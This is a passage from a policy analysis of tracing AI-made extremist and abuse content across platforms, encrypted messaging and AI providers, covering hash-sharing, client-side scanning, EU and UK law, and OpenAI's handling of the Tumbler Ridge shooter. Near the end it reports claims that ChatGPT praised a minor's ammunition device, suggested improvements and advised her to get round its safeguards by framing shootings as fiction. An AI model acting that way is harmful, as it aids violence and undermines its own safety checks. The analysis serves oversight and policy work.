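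A database of known items works best when people repost the same video for ten years, as Islamic State supporters do, and much less well when anyone can ask a model for a new version that has never been hashed. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, criticises the database for covering content but not signs that someone is misusing a model, such as a prompt that gets around safeguards. He wants an intelligence pipeline, possibly within GIFCT, through which AI companies, platforms and governments would collect, check and share these signs. Heath runs an AI safety start-up and has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so he knows the field but may also benefit if companies spend more on it.

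GIFCT's AI working group proposed a portal for sharing threat indicators and, later, a system for following coordinated campaigns across platforms without identifying individual users. This would protect privacy, but the system could reveal a campaign without leading to the account behind it. According to GIFCT's *Year Six Working Groups*, the Signals Community of Practice began in 2026 and brings together members and companies that hope to join, with the aim of improving how they detect threats and share information.

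Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, comes closest to what tracing needs. Fifteen of its 31 member companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*. Most were web links (574,702) or hashes (369,230). Only 6,941 contained account information, but these may have been some of the most useful. In one case, neither Meta nor the payments company Block could have seen the whole network alone, but Block used details Meta shared from an investigation into child abuse material to find 18 connected accounts on its Cash App service.

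Members reported that Lantern's signals contributed to action against about 31,500 accounts in 2025. Reporting is voluntary, so the true figure may be higher. The count is also a poor measure of how many offenders members stopped, because one person can open many accounts.

AI companies were almost absent from this exchange. The number of signals about AI-related material rose from 327 in 2024 to 5,641 in 2025, but all of them were web links submitted by social media companies. Most of the links led to apps that create fake nude pictures. The Tech Coalition planned to bring in more companies that offer AI services during 2026 and to start a group for them. Until they take part, an AI company can seldom learn through Lantern which of its users made a particular picture, although a social media company can learn that a harmful tool exists.

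Lantern also began to overlap with violent extremism in August 2025, when it added a label for "sadistic online exploitation", in which groups force victims into cruelty or self-harm. Members used the label for 171 signals that year. Some of the nihilistic networks that share AI-made tributes to killers also abuse children, so a signal about the abuse could expose an account that makes propaganda. Lantern would not help with a group that only makes propaganda, because its rules limit signals to child sexual exploitation.

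Czerwinsky and Macdonald recommend permanent channels between AI companies and social media platforms. They see promise in GIFCT's new group and in the Frontier Model Forum, where developers of leading models share safety information, although the Forum does not focus on terrorism. They also want a way for outside researchers and violence prevention workers to contribute verified findings, which they think matters most for small, specialised platforms that are unlikely to join a formal channel. They suggest the Alan Turing Institute's repository of AI disinformation incidents as a template.

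### The Cambodian scam of 2025

A case Meta announced in August 2025 shows what direct exchange can achieve. According to the BBC's *WhatsApp deletes over 6.8m accounts linked to scams, Meta says*, a criminal group in Cambodia promoted a fake scooter-rental pyramid scheme by offering people money to like social media posts. The group used ChatGPT to write its messages. It contacted people by text or on WhatsApp, moved them to Telegram, gave them small tasks such as liking TikTok videos, and later asked them for money.

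The evidence was spread across at least four companies. OpenAI had the requests for recruitment messages, WhatsApp had the accounts that contacted people, Telegram had the chats where those people received their tasks, and TikTok had the likes. A request to write a friendly job offer would not have looked like fraud to OpenAI.

Meta, WhatsApp and OpenAI worked together to disrupt the operation. OpenAI banned accounts that had written recruitment messages in English, Spanish and Swahili, according to Digital Watch's *WhatsApp scams prompt Meta crackdown*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) lists TikTok and Telegram among the services the scammers used, but credits Meta and OpenAI with the disruption. If Telegram did nothing, people the scammers had already moved there could have kept losing money.

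Headlines about the announcement make the result look bigger than it was. Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* makes clear that the 6.8 million accounts are all those WhatsApp banned for links to scam centres in the first half of 2025, not the number in this case. The bans did not end the business either. OpenAI's 2026 report on romance and investment scams run from Cambodia, which also began with a lead from WhatsApp, shows that scammers there were still using ChatGPT, though they may have been a different group. Sharing helped both companies find accounts that one of them might have missed, but the people behind such accounts can open new ones.

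Scams are also easier to trace than propaganda. Scammers send similar messages to many strangers, some of whom complain, so a provider has several copies to search for. A propaganda poster shared in a group of Islamic State supporters may go unreported because everyone there wants it. WhatsApp would then have no copy to send to OpenAI, even if the two companies worked closely together.

### Mistakes that spread between companies

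Sharing hashes also creates risks for people who have done nothing wrong. A shared hash shows that a company considered a picture harmful, but neither the hash nor its label shows why a particular user has the picture or what they were doing with it. Labels and members' feedback still help, and a GIFCT working group has reviewed which items belong in the database and how to make it more accurate (GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* summarises the work).

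To limit mistakes, Lantern requires the company that shares a signal to review it by hand first, and the company that receives it to find a violation of its own rules before acting. This is sensible, but it protects users less than it might seem to. Suppose an innocent person has accounts with five member companies, and each company's reviewer has a 10% chance of wrongly upholding a false signal. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the person has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of losing at least one account. In practice, all five reviewers may rely on the same thin evidence, so if one gets it wrong, the others probably will too.

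The consultancy BSR examined these dangers before Lantern's launch in 2023, in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*. BSR warns that companies may fail to explain their decisions, offer an appeal or delete a wrong signal in time. Users can hardly challenge a signal from another company if they don't know it exists. BSR also warns that legal pressure could lead companies to act on every signal automatically, without human review.

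Lantern's members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but the Tech Coalition keeps only the type of each deleted signal and the date. Some deletions may have corrected errors and others may have followed the schedule for removing old data, so the total doesn't show how well corrections work. It would help if Lantern recorded which companies had acted on a signal, so that they could reopen their decisions when the company that shared it withdrew it.

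Small platforms complain instead that they are left out. Joining Lantern takes a thorough application and a dedicated team to investigate signals, and a start-up with five employees may not have one. The GIFCT working group found that few small AI companies take part in joint efforts, although their limited resources make them especially vulnerable to misuse. Lowering the entry requirements would bring in more of them but also give sensitive account details to companies with less experience of protecting them. GIFCT's advisory programme for prospective members is a better answer because it helps companies meet the requirements first. Neither approach would work for a server that an extremist group runs for itself, such as Islamic State's on Rocket.Chat, because its administrators do not want to cooperate.

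The links between AI companies and people who study terrorism are also weak. Heath points out that the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not list terrorism as a separate risk, though all three companies ban terrorist use, and OpenAI and Anthropic report some testing for extremism. These links have strengthened a little. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are on the list of participants in that year's working groups, though OpenAI is not. However, a working group that meets to discuss trends can't pass on a poster two days before a march. A researcher who finds one in a closed group needs a named contact at the provider who can search the log the same day.

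## Detection inside encrypted apps

A copy of a poster leaves an encrypted group only if a member or software on a member's phone shares it.

### Reports from members

ProPublica found that when a WhatsApp user reports a message, reviewers receive that message and the four before it. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the user's phone has already decrypted the messages.

A malicious user could try to report a message that nobody sent. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for Messenger's encrypted "secret conversations" in 2016, prevents this by letting the service stamp a message that it can't read. Suppose Sam sends Rita the picture of the burning station:

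1. Sam's app picks a random key and uses it to calculate a short code from the message, called a commitment. Finding another message and key that give the same code is practically impossible. The app encrypts the message and the key together and attaches the commitment outside the encryption.
2. The service uses a secret key of its own to calculate a second code, the stamp, from the commitment, the two account names and the time. It then delivers everything to Rita.
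3. Rita's app decrypts the message and recalculates the commitment. If the result is wrong, the app refuses to show the message, so Sam can't send her something that she would be unable to report.
4. If Rita reports the message, her app sends the service the message, Sam's random key, the commitment and the stamp. The service recalculates both codes. If they match, Sam's account sent exactly that message.

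Rita can't alter the picture, because the commitment would no longer match. She also can't invent a new message, because she doesn't have the key that makes the stamps.

The details of abuse reporting in encrypted apps are easy to get wrong. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues showed that a sender could make one encrypted attachment that opened as a different picture with each of two keys. The recipient would see an abusive picture, but her report would not include it.

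Franking proves who wrote a message, but only to the service. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) lists deniability among the properties people expect of modern encrypted apps. Deniability means that nobody can prove who wrote a message. With franking, Sam loses this protection against the service but keeps it against a newspaper or an employer, who can't check the stamp.

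A user's report can expose an AI-made picture even if the user doesn't know that AI made it, because the service receives a readable copy and can run a watermark detector on it. But a valid stamp on the message shows only who sent the picture, not who generated it, and the model provider learns nothing unless the service contacts it. Signal's spam reports leave out the message, so they could not give the service a picture to check.

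### Tiplines

A tipline is a number, usually on WhatsApp, to which anyone can forward a suspicious message for fact-checking. Software groups near-identical submissions, so a fact-checker can answer hundreds of people at once.

Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2022) compared submissions to an Indian tipline during the 2019 election with messages in large public WhatsApp groups. The tipline covered the most popular content well, and often received it before it appeared in those groups. This is encouraging for detecting election rumours, but is weak evidence about groups that vet their members.

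Tiplines are probably the best of the methods that leave encryption intact at recognising AI-made content, because the people who run them want to know where it came from. They can upload a picture to a public watermark checker or ask an AI provider to search its log. But a forwarded picture arrives without the name of the person who first posted it, so the provider might find the account that made the picture while nobody knows who put it in the group.

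### Group administrators

WhatsApp administrators can delete members' messages and remove people. In *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 administrators in India whether they would want AI to help. The administrators first wrote group rules with the Meta AI chatbot, then looked at mock-ups of a bot that would read a group's messages, flag problems, suggest rules and send a weekly summary of violations.

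Administrators of large, formal groups, such as those for a university or neighbourhood, liked the idea of a bot that would catch things they would otherwise overlook. Those who ran groups of friends or relatives thought the bot unnecessary or even harmful to relationships. The participants had all attended college and the bot never read a real message, so the study shows what these people wanted but doesn't test how well such a bot would work.

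A moderation bot would have to read the group's messages. Telegram and Discord allow this, but WhatsApp offers no equivalent bots. If WhatsApp let an administrator add one, whoever ran it would in effect join the group and receive everyone's messages, including those of members who objected. If Meta ran the bot, the messages would go directly to a model provider, though not necessarily the one whose model generated the harmful content.

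Group administrators can also ban AI-made pictures, but they would have to recognise them by eye or check them one at a time. In an extremist group, the administrator may be the person making the pictures.

### Metadata and group names

A messaging service can look for suspicious behaviour without reading messages. An account that writes to 500 strangers within hours of being opened is probably sending spam, whatever the messages contain. This method works well against scammers, but it can't distinguish a group of forty people who share one harmful poster a week from any other group of that size.

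Metadata can't show whether a message contains AI-made content. But WhatsApp can see profile and group pictures, so it could run a watermark detector on them. This might identify an AI-made group picture of a masked rider, but it might also identify a hiking club's AI-made group picture.

Metadata can still give a model provider a useful lead, as when WhatsApp alerted OpenAI to the Cambodian scammers. Signal keeps too little metadata to do the same.

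Collecting more metadata would reduce privacy even if every message stayed secret. Knodel and colleagues point out that if most of an app's users belong to one political community, just knowing that someone uses the app can reveal their views.

### Forwarding limits

Forwarding limits can reduce the number of people who see harmful content, although they don't identify it. WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages after it restricted them to one chat at a time in April 2020.

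A small reduction in the number of groups that each group passes propaganda to can have a large effect, because it applies at every round. In Liu and colleagues' model for Uttar Pradesh, a limit that cut this number by a fifth would result in about 245 groups in the last round instead of 730, if the number of rounds stayed the same.

People can get around the forwarding limit by saving a picture and sending it as new. The limit also slows a flood warning as much as a false rumour. It treats AI-made and genuine pictures alike, and the model provider receives no information from it.

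### Client-side scanning

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption. The phone might compare a picture's perceptual hash with those of known images, or run a classifier that can assess previously unseen pictures.

How a phone responds to a match matters as much as how it finds one. Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive and warns the child without telling Apple, so the result stays on the phone. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate*, quotes a reader who contrasts this with the EU's proposals, which are meant to catch adults sharing abuse material. A scanner that reports its user has to send the result to someone else.

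Apple also planned a reporting scanner in 2021, for photos on their way to its iCloud storage. It abandoned the plan in December 2022.

Even a very accurate scanner would make many mistakes. Suppose that people send 10 billion images a day and the scanner wrongly matches one harmless image in a million:

10,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10,000 wrong flags a day

Checking the flags at ten minutes each would take about 210 people working full time. If one image in 10 million is on the list, 1,000 such images are sent each day. A scanner that finds 90% of them produces 900 correct flags a day, so about 8% of its flags are correct.

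Scanners that can recognise new AI-made pictures would probably make many more mistakes. The error rates in this table are illustrative, except for 0.1%, which Gowal and colleagues used when they tested Google's image watermark.

| What the phone looks for | Could it recognise a new AI-made picture? | False-positive rate | Wrong flags per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images, by hash | No, not until someone adds its hash | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
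| Extremist content, by classifier | Sometimes, but without necessarily knowing that AI made it | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| A provider's watermark | Yes, if that provider marked it | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |

A watermark scanner would also correctly flag every harmless picture with a watermark, such as AI-made birthday cards.

A system can reduce wrong reports by waiting for several matches from the same person. If a billion people each send 300 images a month and one image in a million is falsely matched, about 300,000 people would have at least one false match that month, but only about 45 would have two or more. This assumes that errors are independent, but someone who sends ten similar holiday photos might get ten false matches. Apple planned to wait for about 30 matches, a threshold better suited to detecting someone who collects abuse images than a propagandist who posts one poster.

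A scanner's reports would normally go to the messaging service, the police or a child-protection body, not to the model provider. But a provider could supply some of the hashes the scanner checks against. After banning an account for making propaganda, OpenAI could share hashes of the account's pictures, and scanners on phones could then check for copies in encrypted groups. This would connect a provider's log to closed groups more directly than any other method. It would also be a very powerful way to trace where a particular person's pictures had gone.

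### Who controls the list

The main security objection to scanning on phones is that somebody can change what the scanner looks for. The phone's owner can't turn a hash back into a picture, so the hash of a protest leaflet looks just like the hash of an abuse image. A government that wanted to find everyone who had shared the leaflet would only need to add a few hashes to the scanner's list.

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers argued that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across every device. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed a new open letter against indiscriminate scanning just before the EU's December 2026 negotiations.

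Another objection is that attackers have the scanner on their own phones and can study it. Within two weeks of Apple's 2021 announcement, researchers had extracted the company's hashing program from existing software and made pairs of different pictures with the same hash. As with a public watermark detector, an attacker could use such a program to evade detection or to make a harmless picture that would get its recipient flagged.

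Reporting also conflicts with the confidentiality that encryption is meant to provide. Knodel and colleagues explain that outsiders should be unable to learn anything about a message's content, even its first letter or whether it contains a certain word. A scanner that reports to the service that a picture is on the list reveals something about the content, even if no one decrypts the message in transit.

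Child-protection bodies reply that without scanning, some victims have nobody to report for them, because people who trade abuse images in a private group will not report one another. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, wrote in November 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. In April 2024, European police chiefs jointly called for action against the spread of end-to-end encryption because they feared losing evidence of serious crimes.

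Supporters also have an answer to the concern that a single government could add other material, such as a leaflet, to the list of hashes. Apple said it would include only hashes supplied by at least two child-protection organisations under different governments. Levy and Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, argued in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022) that services could scan devices safely in many situations.

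Apple's safeguard would help against one dishonest organisation, but not against a law that required Apple to drop it. Supporters can fairly answer that Apple already controls the software on its phones, so a government could order it to build a scanner from nothing. The disagreement is largely about how much harder that would be than changing the list in an existing scanner. The critics have the better argument on this point, because a company without a scanner can tell a government that it has no such system, and would have to build one in public view.

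The growth of AI-made abuse images gives more reason to act, but it also makes matching against hashes of known images less useful. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* cites European Commission figures showing that reports of newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold in three years, and names AI as one cause. Part of the rise may come from companies looking harder. To the extent that the rise is real, more of the material is too new to be on any hash list, and finding it would take classifiers, which make more mistakes.

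Scanning works less well for extremist propaganda than for child abuse images, because the harm from propaganda depends on who sends it and why. Abuse images are illegal for nearly anyone to possess, so a match is itself strong evidence of a crime.

### AI features inside encrypted apps

Encrypted apps increasingly offer to summarise unread messages or draft a reply. Who can read the messages then depends on where the model runs.

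If an AI model runs on the user's phone, nobody else needs to see the messages it processes. Knodel and colleagues recommend running models this way wherever possible, and Apple and Samsung offer some features that do. But if a user writes to Meta AI in a WhatsApp chat, Meta receives the request and can run its ordinary classifiers on it.

Meta's Private Processing, which it announced in April 2025, is meant to let a large model on Meta's servers handle WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them:

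1. The phone shows an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a real WhatsApp app but not whose it is.
2. It connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address from Meta.
3. The server runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer whose memory even the server's operator should be unable to read. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the software running there, and the phone checks it against a public record of approved versions.
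4. The phone encrypts the messages so that only this software can open them. The software returns a summary and keeps no copy.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) and Google's Private AI Compute (November 2025) follow the same basic approach. All three depend on hardware as well as mathematics. In October 2025, researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from trusted execution environments made by Intel and AMD. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running the server has.

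Knodel and colleagues rule out training a shared model on encrypted messages, and they set two conditions for processing the messages away from the phone. No third party may see or use the messages or anything derived from them, and the system may use them only to fulfil the user's own request.

These conditions leave some room for a safety check. Suppose a man asks for help rewriting a message that urges people to burn down a hostel. A classifier inside the protected environment could make the model refuse. Only he would learn the result, so this is probably compatible with the promise of encryption. Alerting Meta that he had asked for something violent would break that promise, because it would reveal something about his message.

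A check that reports nothing to the provider is much weaker than the provider's usual monitoring. A user can rephrase a request until it works, and nobody can review the user's account or search a log for the result. A company that runs its model this way can see almost as little of the output as WhatsApp can see of an encrypted chat.

In a group, one member can ask an AI feature to summarize everyone else's messages. Knodel and colleagues therefore want AI features to be off by default and say that consent needs particular care in groups. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting stops members from using AI features on a chat's messages, but someone has to switch it on.

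### European law in December 2026

The EU has one temporary law on scanning private messages and is negotiating a permanent one. People often call both "Chat Control".

Messaging services in the EU must normally keep communications confidential. The *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) lets them scan voluntarily for child sexual abuse material and for adults grooming children. A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it. The regulation lasts until 3 April 2028 and replaces an earlier version that expired on 3 April 2026.

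The regulation does not apply to communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend this exclusion to a picture that a phone scans just before encrypting it. France voted for the regulation but objected in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) that this exclusion was very broad. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* notes that governments did not commit to the same exclusion in the permanent law.

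The Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022, and the original version could have required services to scan encrypted messages. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed that the law would cover encrypted services but would not require them to decrypt messages or create access to them, according to the Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse* (2026). WhatsApp might therefore have to assess and reduce risks to children without scanning chats.

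That agreement is not final. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks. The German bar association says the proposal would remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, which could allow companies to use client-side scanning but would not require them to.

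The sides also disagree about who may be scanned and for what. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants searches only for known images and only among specific users, with a judge's approval. The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, and the final negotiating session is due on 8 December. If it fails, the temporary rules continue.

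Some of the evidence in these talks has little to do with encryption. Spain's representative cited more than 1,000 abuse videos that campaigners had found on TikTok, where the company can already see what people post.

Neither law allows scanning for terrorist propaganda. A separate EU regulation from 2021 lets authorities order the removal of terrorist content, but only when it is available to the public. The regulation doesn't cover private messaging, and a group on another service counts as public only if people can join without anyone approving them.

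The EU's definition of child abuse images covers realistic AI-made ones, because it does not require a real child or a camera. The draft permanent law would also cover written instructions for finding, grooming and abusing children, which someone might try to get from a chatbot.

### Powers in Britain and India

Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages, or to make its best efforts to develop such technology. Ministers told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom could issue such an order only if scanning was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. Critics doubt that scanning can be technically feasible without undermining encryption.

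For terrorist content, the same power applies only to public communications. Whether a group counts as public depends on how many people can see its messages, what restrictions it places on newcomers and how easily members can forward what they see. A 5,000-member group with an open invite link might therefore count as public even if it is encrypted, while a vetted group of forty almost certainly would not.

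The broader Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government secretly order a company to keep the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied, so that it can comply with warrants. This can help investigate terrorism as well as child abuse, whether or not AI was involved, but the power is for getting a suspect's data, not for scanning everyone's messages. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from British users in February 2025 after reports of such an order.

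| Law | Scanning of encrypted chats | AI-made child abuse images | Terrorist content in private chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU temporary regulation | Excluded | Covered if realistic, in unencrypted chats | Not covered |
| EU permanent regulation (draft) | No duty to decrypt; voluntary scanning disputed | Covered if realistic | Not covered |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom can order it under strict conditions | Covered | Not covered |
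| UK Investigatory Powers Act | No general scanning; access under warrants | Covered in investigations | Covered in investigations |

*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* explains that India's 2021 rules require large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or authorised official orders it. These orders can cover threats to national security and public order, so they could apply to a poster calling for a riot. WhatsApp has challenged the rule in court, arguing that it would have to keep a trace of everyone's messages to find one sender.

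If WhatsApp identified the first sender, a model provider could compare that person's phone number with its own records. But a screenshot starts a new forwarding chain, so if a worried neighbour sent one to another group to ask whether the threat was real, WhatsApp could identify the neighbour as the first sender when ordered to trace that copy.

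## When providers read chats and when they tell the police

An AI provider, unlike an encrypted messaging service, can usually read its users' chats. It largely decides when its staff read them and when they tell the police.

### What a provider can still read

A provider can search only the chats it has kept. In late 2025, the main companies' published terms differed widely on how long they kept chats. OpenAI erased ChatGPT conversations within about 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it needed them for security or legal reasons. Google erased Gemini conversations after 18 months by default. Anthropic kept Claude conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. With or without that permission, it could keep rule-breaking conversations for two years. Companies revise these terms often, and courts can override them. In 2025 a judge in The New York Times' copyright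 case ordered OpenAI to keep even deleted chats, and the order stood for more than four months.

Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider stores nothing once the model has answered. A classifier can still block a dangerous answer, but no employee can read the exchange later or compare it with earlier ones. The provider also may not know who the user is. If a company builds a homework app on the provider's model, the provider sees only the company's account, and only the company knows which pupil typed the question.

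A few chat services try to keep even their operators from reading conversations. Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike launched Confer, a chatbot that runs its model in a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware Meta uses for WhatsApp's AI features. Lumo, from the Swiss company Proton, encrypts saved chats with a key that only the user holds, but its servers have to read each message to answer it. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, also mentions homomorphic encryption, which would let a server calculate an answer without decrypting the question. Companies are still developing it for AI models.

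| Type of service | What the provider can check during the chat | What its staff can read weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, chat kept | Everything | Everything |
| Ordinary account, chat deleted | Everything | Only what the provider kept for security or legal reasons |
| Business account with no retention | Everything, if it runs a classifier | Normally nothing |
| Service whose operator can't read chats | Only what the protected software checks by itself | Nothing |

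On ordinary accounts, staff time is the tighter limit, because employees mostly read what software has flagged. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a trained reviewer then considers the flagged exchange in context and can send a serious case for a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Banned users can appeal.

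Hardly any propaganda would meet that test. Someone who makes posters for a militant Telegram channel might lose their account, but a poster seldom shows that its maker is about to hurt anyone. Police referral is mainly a tool against people who plan violence themselves, and the best-known failure involved such a person.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge in northern British Columbia, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

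Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account of the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then examined it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not report it to the police because they did not see "credible and imminent planning".

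Some of the staff apparently wanted to go further. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed whether to contact Canadian police about the chats, which described gun violence. The article also lists warning signs outside ChatGPT. Van Rootselaar had apparently made a Roblox game simulating a mass shooting in a mall and had posted about guns on Reddit. Local police had been to her home after she started a fire while on drugs. OpenAI's reviewers probably knew none of this, and the police did not know about the chats.

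After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it missed this account. The company found it only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now refer a user who may be about to attack someone, even if the user hasn't told ChatGPT the target, weapon or date. She says that under the new rule, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.

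OpenAI began working with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before the letter of 26 February, and so before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention whether anyone rechecked recent bans against the new criteria. That would have taken relatively little work, because reviewers had already read those conversations, and it might have brought Van Rootselaar to police attention in time.

Whether a referral would have stopped her is harder to judge. An officer who read the chats in June 2025 would have had eight months to connect them with the fire. But the officer might also have visited her, found nothing illegal and left.

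### What Canada and the courts have done since

The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that new rules could follow if OpenAI did not act quickly. O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of how sensitive the automated system should be. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the company for publishing its community safety post days later without mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

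Families and survivors have sued OpenAI and Altman in California. There were seven cases by September, and *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reported 30 more from school staff and students. According to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026), British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new cases on OpenAI, saying it had walked away from mediation. The province has since sued as well.

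OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is partly about convenience, since the witnesses and records are in the province. It also draws attention to everyone else who might have prevented the attack.

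OpenAI is resisting disclosure in Canada too. In October it went to court to challenge an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI lost a similar dispute in California on 3 December. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and provincial privacy law, but neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

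The logs matter because the lawsuits now concern what ChatGPT wrote as well as what OpenAI failed to report. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The magazine Mother Jones reported in the autumn that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had made "super cute" and suggested improvements. It also reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If this is right, OpenAI could have done better in how ChatGPT responded to her as well as in reporting her.

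### Two kinds of mistake

A provider that loosens its rule for reporting users to the police misses fewer people who go on to attack, but reports more people who never would have.

Suppose 1,000 cases reach a provider's most senior reviewers in three months, and 20 of these users will attack someone unless somebody intervenes. The other 980 include novelists, worried relatives and people in distress. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the trade-off works.

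| When the provider tells the police | Future attackers reported | Future attackers missed | Other people reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the target, means and timing are clear | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Also when other signs suggest danger | 14 | 6 | 180 |
| In every case | 20 | 0 | 980 |

The flexible rule finds eight more attackers than the strict one, but it also reports 170 more people who aren't attackers, or about 21 for each additional attacker found. Reporting everyone finds the last six attackers but adds another 800 people who aren't, or about 133 for each. A person could therefore reasonably support OpenAI's new rule and still oppose a much looser one.

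The police also won't stop every attacker reported to them. If they stop one in five, the flexible rule prevents 1.6 more attacks than the strict one, with about 106 wrong reports per attack prevented. Reporting everyone adds about 667 wrong reports for each further attack prevented.

More generally, a provider should report a user when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

p × q × H > (1 − p) × C

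Here *p* is the chance that the user will attack, *q* is the chance that the police will stop the attack if they know about the user, *H* is the harm an attack would do, and *C* is the harm of a wrong report. If an attack is 300 times as bad as a wrong report and *q* is one in five, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 1.6% chance of attacking. Nearly everyone it reported near that threshold would be harmless.

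This makes OpenAI's June 2025 threshold for reporting look too strict. Reviewers who wait for credible and imminent planning require something close to proof, while the calculation favors reporting even people who will probably do nothing. But the result depends on *C* and *q*, which both change with the reporting rule. If police receive ten times as many reports, they will investigate each one less thoroughly, so *q* falls.

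*C* also varies greatly between people. A wrong report may lead to an awkward conversation at the front door for a novelist, but sending armed officers to someone in a psychotic crisis could be dangerous. A mother who pastes in her son's violent messages to ask what they mean could end up reporting him to the police without choosing to.

Reviewers can't solve this by excusing anything that looks like fiction. If the Mother Jones account is right, ChatGPT suggested that Van Rootselaar use fiction as a disguise. Earlier chapters of a novel don't prove that a user is harmless either, because a patient attacker can write those too.

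### Whether people stop talking

A more flexible rule may also change what people tell a chatbot. In the example, the flexible rule catches 70% of future attackers and the strict rule catches 30%. If the flexible rule drove more than about 57% of future attackers to services that nobody monitors, it would catch fewer than the strict rule.

Careful organisations might well switch providers. The Boko Haram units already had accounts with several, so switching would be easy for them. Teenagers may be less careful. Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account even though she knew that OpenAI had banned her.

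The effect on harmless users is probably the larger concern. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might describe them to a chatbot before he tells anyone else. If he expects the police to read them, he may tell nobody, and then neither a therapist nor a reviewer can help. How often this happens is an open question worth testing with surveys before and after a provider changes its rule.

Providers can take steps short of calling the police, which may frighten fewer people. OpenAI says in its community safety post that it may notify the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress, without giving them the chat. It also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if the adult may need support. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said in October that it was working on ways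 to intervene earlier when someone fixates on violence, and that ChatGPT would give users of any age less detail about past mass attacks.

These measures suit a confused or frightened person better than a determined one. A parent can also be the wrong person to tell, as in the case of Van Rootselaar, whose victims included her mother.

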